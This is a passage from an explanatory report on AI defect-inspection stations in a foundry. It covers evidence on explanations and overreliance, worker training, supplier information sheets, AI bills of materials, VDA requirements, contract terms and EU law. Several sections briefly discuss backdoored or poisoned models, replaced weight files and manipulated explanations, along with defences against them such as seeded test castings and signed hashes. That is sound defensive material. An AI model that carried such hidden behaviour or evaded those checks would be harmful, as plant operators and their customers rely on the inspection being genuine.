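More recent studies from outside industry fit this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the study, these results do not justify concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

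*AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and laypeople AI suggestions for a tutoring task. Wrong suggestions, with or without explanations, led participants to make more mistakes than a control group without AI. When the suggestions came without explanations, tutors followed 66.0% of the wrong ones and laypeople followed 75.5%.

Explanations may also raise trust without anyone checking whether it is deserved. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model describe heatmaps and similar charts in plain words for 128 end users. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised the users' sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The gains appeared in all seven scenarios, which suggests that readers like such texts. But the experiment measured how people felt about the AI, so the extra trust could be a benefit or a danger. A supplier that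 adds a conversational explanation to its station might make the foundry's staff more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

The heatmap itself may be misleading. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) compares four types of neural network on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. The researchers blacked out the pixels that a heatmap marked as important and measured how quickly the network's score fell. If the heatmap shows what the network uses, the score should fall early. On their measure, where lower is better, one combination of network and heatmap method reached 0.21, while the other three came to between 0.43 and 0.53. A slower method, which hides random parts of the image and measures how the score changes, reached about 0.1 for every network. Blurring the pixels instead of blacking them out reversed the order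 of the networks, so the result also depends on how the test is set up.

This limits how far the foundry can rely on the result from Zug. The heatmaps there showed workers where a board deviated from a faultless one, and a missing component is easy to confirm at a glance. A heatmap of what influences a classifier's output may be much harder to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five earlier studies in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand. This would explain why results differ so much between tasks. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites research that links overreliance to difficult tasks and elaborate explanations.

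Working conditions in the foundry also differ from those in the Zug experiment. In Zug, 14% of the boards were defective, and about nine in ten boards the model flagged had a defect, compared with one in five flagged castings in the foundry. The experiment lasted no longer than 35 minutes, so it provides little evidence about attention in the seventh hour of a shift. The foundry's worker cannot judge every casting because one arrives every three seconds. She could use heatmaps at the reject bin, where checking 248 castings at five seconds each would take about 20 minutes per shift. This would save good castings but not recover defective ones that had already passed.

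Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can fool explanation methods, so staff might see a reassuring heatmap even at a manipulated station. CISA and its co-authors recommend explanations as an aid for staff but leave open whether today's tools are adequate for OT, a caution the experiments support.

### Workers have always used machines they did not understand

A production manager might find this overcautious, since factory staff have worked for generations with equipment they don't fully understand. Few forklift drivers can explain the hydraulics, and most people who use a control panel have never seen the PLC program behind it.

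As the manager says, a shift worker does not need to know what happens inside the network. Overreliance and skill loss also predate AI, since they already occurred in the plants Bainbridge described, which ran on software that engineers could read. But the forklift driver knows how her machine fails. She feels a worn brake getting worse because the truck takes longer to stop, and if the truck does something odd, a mechanic can usually find the cause. The camera station, by contrast, may classify two castings differently even though they look identical to the worker. Its lamp and counter keep working while its accuracy falls, and even the supplier may not find out why.

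Ignorance can also make people trust a machine too little. Lee and colleagues note that engineers find it hard to trust models whose workings are unclear, and in Zug the workers without heatmaps often overruled a model that was right. A worker who distrusts the station may switch it off when it is needed. Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the workers would switch the process to manual.

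Staff training can therefore follow the example of forklift training. Staff need to know how the component behaves, how it fails and what to do when it does, and they can learn this without studying neural networks.

### What training should cover

CISA and its co-authors want OT teams to learn the basics of AI and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). They also want teams to practise checking an AI component's outputs against other sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do if an output is wrong.

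The second source has to be independent. If an intruder falsifies the vibration readings in the historian, the maintenance model and the trend chart on the control screen will both show a healthy bearing, because both use those readings. A technician who listens to the bearing or measures its temperature with a hand-held thermometer gets information that the intruder has not altered. For castings, a second camera under the same lamp is a weak check. A dye that seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible is better, but it is too slow to use on every part.

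The shift worker can learn a quick test for the sabotage that does not show up on the reject counter. At the start of each shift, she sends ten castings with known defects past the camera and calls the quality engineer if the station misses two or more. Assuming that the ten castings are typical and independent, the test leads to a call 99% of the time if the detection rate has fallen from 98% to 49%, and less than 2% of the time if it is still 98%. The test would not detect a backdoor if none of the ten castings contains its trigger.

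Bainbridge suggested preserving manual skill by letting workers control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where this is impractical. In the foundry, a worker inspecting by hand for half an hour, at five seconds per casting, would see 360 castings and on average fewer than two defects, so practice on ordinary production would teach very little. A mix of good castings and stored defective ones would be more useful, particularly if it includes defects the station has missed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when they saw reasons against them. A trainer could likewise ask workers why the station might be wrong about a given casting.

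No exercise can cover faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults. She found it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. A practical strategy for the foundry would be to set aside all castings made since the last successful check, inspect a sample by hand and save the station's settings and logs before anyone restarts it. Those records help distinguish an attack from a quirk. The worker also needs permission to do this without first proving that the station is at fault.

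In training, the quality engineer should practise treating an unexplained error as a possible security incident, and the security engineer should learn the station's normal connections and what stops working when they are cut. Both would benefit from rehearsing an incident together, since each has information the other lacks.

VDA's guide for the car industry takes its definition of AI competence from the EU's AI Act and lists four areas of competence: AI concepts, data and statistics, the use of language models, and awareness of risks and law. Quality staff should be able to interpret probabilities, question a model's results and compare them with expert knowledge. VDA considers a basic to advanced level sufficient for most of the seven established roles, such as supplier quality and auditing, and expects up to expert level in four new data roles. The eleven roles do not include shift workers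 at the machine or security engineers.

VDA does not estimate how many people already have these skills, and survey figures on AI skills among manufacturing staff are hard to find. Adoption surveys count the companies that use AI but do not measure whether a night shift can recognise a failing component. A plant can roughly gauge its own staff's knowledge by asking each shift how many rejects are normal, how to bypass the station and whom to call at night.

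## What the supplier should tell the plant operator

The foundry's night shift knows how many rejects are normal only if somebody has told them. Much of that knowledge comes from the supplier, which has tested the camera station, chosen its threshold and probably seen it fail at other customers' plants. A foundry gets more useful information if it first works out which decisions its staff have to make and then asks for the facts they need for each one. If it asks for "all documentation" instead, the supplier may send 300 pages about the network's architecture and never mention that the station rejects damp castings.

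### What each reader has to decide

The quality engineer decides which castings the station may inspect and when the station needs a new test. To do this, she needs the supplier to tell her the station's intended use and its operating envelope, meaning the range of materials, conditions and inputs for which the supplier has shown that it works. If alloy C lies outside the envelope, she can test the station on that alloy herself or have those castings inspected by hand.

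She also needs error rates for each condition and the number of castings each rate is based on. A supplier can advertise a 98% detection rate whether its software caught 98 of 100 defective castings or 980 of 1,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could be as high as 6% in the first case but only 3% in the second. Finally, she needs the known failure states and the fallback behaviour, meaning what the reject signal does when the software stops. If the foundry then had to inspect a shift's 10,000 castings by hand, at five seconds each, the work would take almost 14 hours and require two inspectors at short notice.

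The security engineer decides which connections to allow, which updates to install and whether a newly reported weakness affects the plant. She needs to know where the model and its data came from, which software the station contains, what it connects to and how it receives updates. She also needs the hash of the weight file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. The common method SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters, which changes completely if a single weight changes. If the hash she calculates matches the one the supplier published, she has the file that the supplier released. A match does not rule out that somebody poisoned the training data before the release.

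After a fault, logs help the plant operator work out what happened. CISA and its co-authors recommend recording an AI system's inputs and outputs with time stamps. A log that contains only "pass" and "reject" would show a jump from 250 to 400 rejects per shift. A log with the score, threshold and model version for each casting would also show whether the scores had risen gradually over weeks, which suggests drift, or had changed overnight with an update.

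The shift worker decides whether the line keeps running, so she needs a few signs that the AI component is failing and a short instruction for each. She does not need the model's architecture or hash.

### An information sheet for the inspection station

The following one-page sheet uses invented entries that match the station described so far. The last column shows who can supply each entry.

| Reader | Item | Entry | Who can supply it |
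|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Intended use | Finds surface cracks and pores; unsuitable for internal defects | Supplier |
| Engineer | Operating envelope | Alloys A and B, dry castings, supplied lamp, up to 25 castings a minute | Supplier |
| Engineer | Missed defects | 18 of 900 overall; 8 of 40 cracks near an edge | Supplier |
| Engineer | False rejects | 400 of 20,000 good castings | Supplier |
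| Engineer | Not tested | Alloy C | Supplier |
| Engineer | Known failure state | Rejects damp castings | Supplier |
| Engineer | Fallback | If the software stops, the reject signal stays off and castings pass uninspected | Supplier |
| Security | Casting images for training | 84,000 from 11 foundries; no alloy recorded for a third of them | Supplier; the missing alloys may remain unknown |
| Security | Pre-trained network | Name, version, publisher, hash of the downloaded file | Supplier |
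| Security | Photographs behind that network | Public collection; label checks: question sent, no answer yet | Model maker |
| Security | Hidden behaviour | None found in tests | May remain unknown |
| Security | Software parts | Machine-readable list attached | Supplier |
| Security | Connections | Image upload every night; remote maintenance on request | Supplier |
| Security | Updates | Signed file, installed only after the foundry agrees | Supplier |
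| Security | Weight file | SHA-256 hash, 64 characters | Supplier |
| Security | Log | Score, threshold and model version for each casting, kept for 90 days | Supplier |
| Shift worker | Normal shift | About 250 rejects, four in five of them good castings | Foundry, after a trial |
| Shift worker | Signs of failure | Fewer than 200 or more than 300 rejects in a shift; 20 minutes without a reject; two misses among the ten test castings | Supplier and foundry |
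| Shift worker | What to do | Set aside everything since the last successful check, save the logs, call the quality engineer | Supplier and foundry |

The supplier can fill in most of the sheet from its own records and tests. It needs the model maker only for information about the public photographs. The foundry has to provide the normal number of rejects, because the supplier cannot know this without having measured the plant's defect rate.

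The line on missed defects shows why the breakdown matters. The station misses 2% of defects overall, but 20% of cracks near an edge. An engineer who knows this can ask whether a second camera angle would help. If the sheet gave only the average, she would not learn about the problem near edges until a customer reported it.

The supplier should write "not recorded", "recorded but confidential" or "not tested" rather than leave a field blank. The foundry can then stop asking for a record that nobody made, ask for an independent review of a confidential one, or run its own tests on alloy C if the supplier has not.

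### Data sheets and model cards

Several standard formats already cover parts of this information. A dataset data sheet, which AI researchers modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components, records who gathered a collection of data and why, what the data contain, how people labelled them and which uses they suit. For the foundry, the most useful part would be a count of casting images by alloy, lamp and type of defect. But the data sheet covers only the data, and two suppliers could train on the same 84,000 images and deliver stations with very different miss rates.

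A model card usually covers only the trained model. But the foundry buys a machine in which that model depends on a lamp, a threshold and a reject signal, and the maker of a public network knows nothing about any of them. The supplier therefore has to test the adapted model in the finished station and write its own card for it, rather than just link to the public network's card.

### The AI bill of materials

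A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product. If somebody finds a weakness in a widely used image library, a plant with SBOMs for all its machines can search them for the library's name and find the affected machines within minutes. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. If a public neural network turns out to have a backdoor, the foundry can search for it in the same way, without waiting for the supplier to work out which customers to warn.

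In December 2025, CISA and its co-authors advised plant operators to request a software bill of materials (SBOM) and to clarify where the models in a product come from and where they run. At that time, they considered the minimum contents of an SBOM to be the same for AI as for other software. For possible additions, they referred readers to BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper from the G7 cybersecurity agencies.

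The concept now has a successor in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) first guidance on the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials, developed between August 2025 and February 2026 and issued on 12 May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists its seven clusters: metadata about the list, system-level properties, models, dataset properties, infrastructure, security properties and key performance indicators. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that some elements, such as hashes, licences and dependencies, are familiar from ordinary software lists. Others are specific to AI, including a model's lineage, the provenance and sensitivity of its datasets, and its protection against misleading inputs and prompt injection.

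The AI elements supplement the ordinary list, and CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general requirements for that list on 29 July. A contract that the foundry signs now should name both documents and their dates. It should also provide for later versions, because ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the AI elements to change with the technology, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

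Such a list covers much of what the security engineer needs. It has no cluster for the shift worker, and the quality engineer will probably still need a separate breakdown of error rates for her own castings. A complete list also doesn't guarantee a good product. The entry "84,000 casting images, 11 sources" would be correct even if tired inspectors had labelled a tenth of the cracked castings as good.

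Evidence that factories receive these lists is hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) looks at how supply and demand could bring AI bills of materials into use. It cites support from governments and a working group that has set out key use cases. These are reasons to produce the lists, but they do not show that machine builders deliver them.

### AI records in the Asset Administration Shell

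German industry has its own format, the Asset Administration Shell, which is a standard digital record for a piece of industrial equipment. IEC 63278-1 defines its structure. Meyer, Böll and Legat (2025) explain in *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* that the shell stores information in submodels, each with defined properties that other companies' software can interpret. One submodel might hold the station's contact details and another its maintenance manual.

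*Artificial Intelligence Model Nameplate* (2025), from the Industrial Digital Twin Association (IDTA), is a submodel template for describing a trained model. IDTA published it in February 2025 with two companions, *Artificial Intelligence Dataset* (2025) and *Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (2025). The nameplate requires a product identifier, a version, a contact person, the storage location of the model and the kind of learning. It also requires sections on inputs, outputs, training results and technical details such as the programming language. A reference to the training dataset is optional.

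For the camera station, a supplier could enter "images" as the input, "supervised" as the kind of learning and "0.98" as the result. The template has no field for intended use, operating limits, failure states or a file hash. Its example of a training result is 0.96848, without the metric or the sample size. Its example of a storage location is a folder on a developer's Windows desktop, which would be useless to a customer.

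These gaps are understandable, because IDTA designed the template to document training so that a company can manage its models, reuse them and find the colleague responsible. However, one optional part would help a buyer a great deal, because it records which network a model was adapted from and can link to that network's nameplate. If each company in the chain filled in this part, the foundry could follow the links from its station back to the public model.

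The template has official status, since every template with an IDTA number has passed the association's review, as its register *AAS Submodel Templates* explains. The review does not cover whether suppliers use the template, and public figures on how many fill it in for customers are hard to find. Until the template has the missing fields, a supplier can attach the one-page sheet to the station's digital record as an ordinary document.

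### What the German car industry asks for

VDA's March 2026 volume matters to any foundry that casts car parts, although it is a recommendation and is binding only if a contract requires it. It bases the amount of documentation on risk. A company rates its AI system in seven groups, including regulation, transparency, financial risk and the safety relevance of the product. Each group gets a class from AIQM-1 (low) to AIQM-3 (high), and the highest class given to any group applies to the whole system.

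A system that is largely a black box and whose important decisions people mostly cannot follow falls into AIQM-3, the highest class, for its lack of transparency alone. The class determines how many of the volume's 37 requirements apply: 12 in the lowest class, 26 in the middle one and all 37 in the highest, although one of them concerns only generative AI. The requirements that apply only in AIQM-3 include full documentation of the training and its known limits, versioned records of data, algorithms, hardware and software, and complete test results for every version. VDA gives structured data sheets and a model card as examples of suitable evidence.

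This gives suppliers an awkward incentive to add heatmaps to a station and call it "partly explainable". If no other group had a high rating, the station would then drop to AIQM-2, and 11 requirements would no longer apply, including those for the data sheets and the model card. Heatmaps don't replace these documents, so the foundry should ask for the documents even if the station is rated AIQM-2.

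Some requirements apply in every class. At handover, the supplier should give the customer clear information about what the system does, its limits and its potential risks, and both sides should agree on a support procedure. Training should also be reproducible, which includes recording the random seed, the starting number from which the software derives its random choices. With the same seed, software and images, the supplier can train the same network again. To investigate a suspicious batch, it could then retrain without one customer's images and compare the two results. VDA considers reproducible training impossible for generative AI and asks for extra monitoring and tests instead.

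For camera inspection, VDA also warns that a confidence score is not a measured value and should not be used to prove that an inspection process is capable. A supplier that advertises "average confidence 97%" is only reporting the network's own scores. The foundry needs counts of right and wrong decisions on castings whose condition has been established by other means.

VDA wrote the detailed requirements for companies that develop an AI system for a particular purpose. A foundry that buys such a system can answer few of them itself and has to ask its supplier about the rest. VDA does not automatically advise against using a system that leaves a requirement unmet, but it expects the company to assess the remaining risk and act on it. "Not recorded" is therefore an acceptable answer from a supplier, but the foundry then has to deal with the resulting risk.

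### Contract terms

A sheet describes the station as delivered, so the contract has to cover what happens when the supplier later changes the software, learns of a fault or wants the foundry's images. CISA and its co-authors recommend several contract terms, which are voluntary and separate from any legal requirements.

They want vendors to give explicit details of all AI features in a product. For the foundry, this should include features added later. An update that lets the station adjust its own threshold replaces a readable setting with another learned behaviour, so the supplier should announce the update beforehand.

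They also want vendors to notify customers of any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices do not cover this. If the supplier discovers at another foundry that its network overlooks a certain type of crack, that is not a security hole, so nobody has to publish a warning. A useful clause sets a deadline for notifying the customer. If a faulty update cuts the detection rate from 98% to 49%, about 75 more defective castings leave a plant running three shifts each day, or roughly 370 in total if the supplier waits five days to send an e-mail.

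A data clause should state whether the supplier may train on the foundry's images. CISA and its co-authors acknowledge that operators may refuse this to protect intellectual property. "We use your data to improve our service" is too vague, because it could cover training a model that a competitor buys. The foundry might let the supplier use the images only for the foundry's own station. It should set this limit before the first upload, because deleting the images later does not remove their influence from a trained model.

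Plants should also ask whether a product can run on their premises, or at least without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. A supplier may answer "yes" even if the station checks its licence online once a week and stops when the check fails. The contract should state how long the station runs without a connection and which functions stop. The foundry can test this during acceptance by unplugging the network cable.

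The last of these terms gives the operator the right to switch AI features off itself, under conditions set in advance. For the station, the parties must define what "off" means. The foundry needs to choose whether the gate will let every casting through, divert every casting or stop the conveyor. The right is of little use if switching off the network also disables the camera that inspectors would use for manual inspection.

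CISA and its co-authors also suggest that plants carry out regular security audits themselves or obtain proof that the vendor does. For cloud services, they want clauses on access, incident response and the right to audit.

A car maker that orders 200 stations can insist on all this, but a foundry that buys only one may not have the bargaining power. A small foundry can sometimes strengthen its position by passing on its own customers' requirements. If it has to choose, it will probably gain more from notice of faults and control over the off switch than from a long description of the training data, because the first two limit the damage from faults that no document mentions.

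### Trade secrets

Suppliers object that disclosure would harm their business. They may have spent years collecting casting images, and a competitor with the images or the weight file could copy the product. They have also promised their customers confidentiality. The foundry has reason to respect that promise, because the same promise keeps its own images from other foundries.

But very little on the sheet is secret in this sense. Miss rates, untested alloys, network connections and signs of failure would not help anyone build a rival station. Disclosing them may lose the supplier a sale, which gives it a motive to hide them but is also why a buyer needs them. IBM's high transparency score suggests that openness need not ruin a business.

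Some entries are harder to judge. If only one foundry in the region casts a certain alloy, listing the number of images for that alloy identifies the customer. The supplier could give a range, such as "more than 1,000", or combine similar alloys. Details of the architecture and known weaknesses could help an attacker construct misleading inputs. CISA and its co-authors warn that network diagrams, asset inventories and similar engineering records remain useful to attackers for a long time, and a completed sheet resembles such a record. The foundry can post the shift worker's lines next to the machine and show the security lines only to people who need them.

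An independent assessor can examine the images themselves. She signs a confidentiality agreement, works on the supplier's premises and takes no images away. She can count the images by alloy, search for near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets, and have an experienced inspector relabel a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 sampled labels are wrong, the error rate is about 2% and very likely below 3%, so the 84,000 images very likely have no more than about 2,500 wrong labels. The foundry receives these numbers without seeing other customers' castings.

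Plants already accept certified safety parts on a similar basis, although an assessor can learn more from the design of such a part than from the station's weights. Shared test methods are also immature. DIN and DKE's *Fortschrittsbericht Deutsche Normungsroadmap Industrie 4.0* (2024) reported initial progress on test methods and conformity assessment for AI in general, but no significant progress on versions specific to connected industry. The assessor's report should therefore list exactly what she checked. One report can serve all the supplier's customers, which spreads the cost, but an assessor chosen and paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient.

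### Documents that nobody reads

A production manager may reasonably object that the foundry already has shelves full of manuals and doesn't need another. People skip long documents, and evidence that better AI documentation improves decisions on a factory floor is hard to find. Delivering 37 completed VDA forms without an instruction for the night shift hardly makes the foundry safer.

However, much of the material does not need a reader. Software searches a bill of materials and compares hashes, and a person is needed only when something matches or fails to match. Other records are needed once in five years, when a customer returns a cracked casting and the foundry has to find out which version of the network passed it.

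The remaining lines are for people, and they should be few and lead to an action. The shift worker's part of the sheet has three lines. The foundry can check whether they work by asking a worker at 2 a.m. what she would do after 20 minutes without a reject. If she has to look for the sheet, it hangs in the wrong place. If she finds it and still doesn't know what to do, the supplier or the quality engineer should rewrite it.

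### Statements that the buyer cannot check

The hardest objection to answer is that a supplier can write anything it likes. A foundry that receives a neat sheet with wrong numbers may even be worse off than one with no sheet, because it stops looking for problems.

Many entries are easy to check. The security engineer can record the station's network traffic for a week and compare it with the declared connections. She can also calculate the hash of the weight file and stop the software to see what the reject signal does. The quality engineer can test the error rates. For example, she can send 200 defective castings past the camera and reject the supplier's claim that the station catches 98% if it misses ten or more. If the claim is true, the chance of wrongly rejecting it is below 1%. If the station catches only 92%, she has about a 96% chance of rejecting the claim.

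She must not take those 200 castings from the station's own reject bin, because the test would then cover only defects the station has already caught. To find 200 defective castings independently, someone would have to inspect about 40,000 by hand, which takes about 55 hours at five seconds each. An independent laboratory could keep a set of defective castings and use it to test stations from several suppliers. The set would have to stay secret, because a supplier that had photographed the castings could train its model on the photographs. The laboratory's results would let the foundry compare products, but the foundry would still need a smaller test with its own alloys and lighting.

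Statements about the past are harder to check, because no test of the finished station reveals which images the supplier used. Signed provenance records can help. The supplier calculates separate hashes for the training images, the public network and the finished weight file, writes them into a dated record, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. If the model maker has also signed a record for the public network, the foundry can check that both records contain the same hash for it and so trace the model's origin one step further back.

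The signature prevents the supplier from changing the record later without detection, but it does not guarantee that the record is true. A supplier can sign a false statement or an accurate record of poisoned images. If the network later fails on alloy B, an assessor can ask for the images, calculate their hash and compare it with the one in the record. This gives the supplier a good reason to be accurate from the start, provided that it keeps the images and the contract gives the assessor access.

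No one can prove that the supplier has deleted the foundry's images from every backup, or that the public network contains no backdoor. A supplier that writes "unknown" on those lines of the sheet therefore deserves more trust than one that writes "none".

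## What laws and standards require

A contract can oblige the supplier to fill in the foundry's information sheet, but a small foundry may not be able to negotiate such a contract. European law requires much of the same information for AI that protects people from machines, but mostly for the benefit of authorities, and some of these requirements apply only from 2028. The law requires very little for an ordinary inspection station.

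The central law is the EU's AI Act of 2024. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the additions in green and the deletions in red. Under the act, the provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market, here the supplier, and the deployer is the company that uses it, here the foundry.

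### Is the inspection station high-risk?

Most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the product. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and the safety of water, gas and electricity supplies.

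The European Union's Omnibus adds an Article 6(1a), which excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control from the definition of a safety component. This largely settles whether the foundry's station is a safety component. If the castings are door handles, the station clearly falls outside the definition.

A station that inspects brake parts is harder to classify. Under Article 6(1b), a system counts as a safety component after all if its failure would endanger health and safety, and passing a cracked brake part might do that. The paragraph does not specify whether the danger has to come from the machine or may come from the goods it inspects. But the station would still not be high-risk under Article 6(1), because the second condition is that the law requires an independent assessment, and machinery law does not require one for an ordinary inspection machine.

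The foundry might also buy a robot with a camera system that has been trained to recognise people and stops the arm when somebody comes too close. This system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. It is high-risk if machinery law also requires an independent assessment. The two cameras could be classified differently even if their networks were almost identical, because classification depends on a system's purpose, not its opacity.

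A change of use can make a system high-risk. If the foundry began to judge individual moulders by the number of rejects from their moulds, it would be using the station to monitor workers' performance, a use listed in Annex III. The foundry would then probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts or pressure equipment. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, these dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

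Article 10 requires providers to manage how training data is sourced, labelled and cleaned, and to identify remaining gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. A supplier with no record of the alloy for a third of its training images would struggle to show that its data meets these criteria.

The provider describes all this in the technical documentation required by Article 11. Under Annex IV, it must cover the provenance of the training data, their main characteristics and the labelling procedure, which is close to what the foundry's quality engineer wants to know. But the documentation is for authorities and assessment bodies, and a buyer has no right to it. Smaller providers may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up.

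Buyers get the instructions for use under Article 13. These must cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, human oversight and maintenance. They must include information about the training data only "when appropriate", which gives the supplier considerable discretion.

Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, manipulated pre-trained components and misleading inputs. The article does not require proof that a model contains no backdoor.

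Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The exemption would cover many of the public image networks on which industrial products are built.

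Under the Omnibus, if a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, as the foundry would by using it to judge its moulders, the original provider must hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an incentive to put this statement in their manuals, so a buyer should look for it before giving a component a new task.

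Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

**General-purpose models.** Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025 to makers of models that can perform many different tasks. They must document the model for the authorities, inform companies that build it into products, and publish a summary of the training content. According to Legal 500, the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The article is relevant to the foundry's maintenance assistant because it runs on a large language model, but the detailed information goes to the assistant's vendor, and the foundry can read only the public summary. The article does not help with the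 inspection station, because a network that only classifies images would not normally count as a general-purpose model.

**AI literacy.** Article 4 is one of the few parts of the act that apply to the station. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission wanted to drop this duty for companies. Parliament and the member states kept a weaker version, under which companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) describes it as closer to a duty to make an effort than to achieve a result. A short course on the station's typical errors, with an attendance list, would probably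 satisfy it.

### Machinery with learned safety functions

The Omnibus's biggest change for factories was moving machinery from Section A of the act's Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Articles 10 to 15 do not. The robot's person detector is therefore still high-risk under the AI Act, but the requirements for it will come from machinery law. Read literally, the change also removes the AI literacy duty for the robot but not for the inspection station.

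To fill the gap, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The list of rules to carry over does not include Articles 25 and 26. Unless the Commission adds something similar, a company that supplies a learned component to a robot maker will have no AI-specific duty to share information with that maker.

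The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains rules on learning systems. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the legislative tracker of the trade association AREA (2026). Its list of safety components includes those "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". To certify such a component, a manufacturer must involve an independent assessor, called a notified body.

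The regulation has 38 definitions but does not define "self-evolving". A person detector that adjusts its weights during operation clearly qualifies. If its weights stay fixed after training, the manufacturer could argue that it does not evolve. The detector might then count as an ordinary protective device for detecting people, which a manufacturer can assess itself if it applies the relevant harmonised standards. This matters in practice because most industrial networks have fixed weights, and they are no easier to understand than networks whose weights change.

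For self-evolving machinery, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, from the ways its behaviour is meant to evolve. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. For all machinery, logs of interventions and of safety software versions must cover five years. Both kinds of record serve "exclusively" to show an authority that the machinery conforms, so these provisions give a plant operator investigating an accident no right to them.

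Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires protection against corruption. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them from accidental or deliberate changes. The machine must show at any time which software it needs for safe operation, and it must collect evidence of changes. This would cover the robot's weight file, so an intruder who replaced it should leave a trace, but it probably does not cover training images poisoned at the supplier before the machine was built.

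Authorities may also request source code or programming logic if they need it to check safety. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines source code as software written so that it is unambiguous and understandable to humans, so a file with twelve million weights does not fit the definition.

Some of this law's requirements help plant operators. Manufacturers must disclose remaining risks in the instructions, enable users to test the safety functions where applicable, and describe the test procedures where appropriate. They must also reduce strain on workers by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", a problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. The general rules also apply to the inspection station's gate, because it has a drive and moving parts. These rules protect the worker's fingers from the gate but don't limit how many cracked castings it lets through.

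### Cybersecurity duties for products and plants

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. It covers the station, which sends signals to a PLC and images to its supplier. The main duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess the cybersecurity risks, check third-party components with due care, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also draw up a software bill of materials, but may decide whether to give it to customers.

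The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already in use. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours, and inform affected users. If an intruder used the station's remote maintenance connection to replace the weight file, the foundry should hear about the weakness from its supplier. The law defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A planted backdoor arguably meets this definition, but a tendency to miss cracks near an edge usually does not.

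The Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system's declaration of conformity shows that it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, the system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus repeats this rule.

NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, regulates companies, not products. Member states had to turn it into national law by 17 October 2024, and Germany's act took effect in December 2025. Covered companies must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers, and train their management. They must give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

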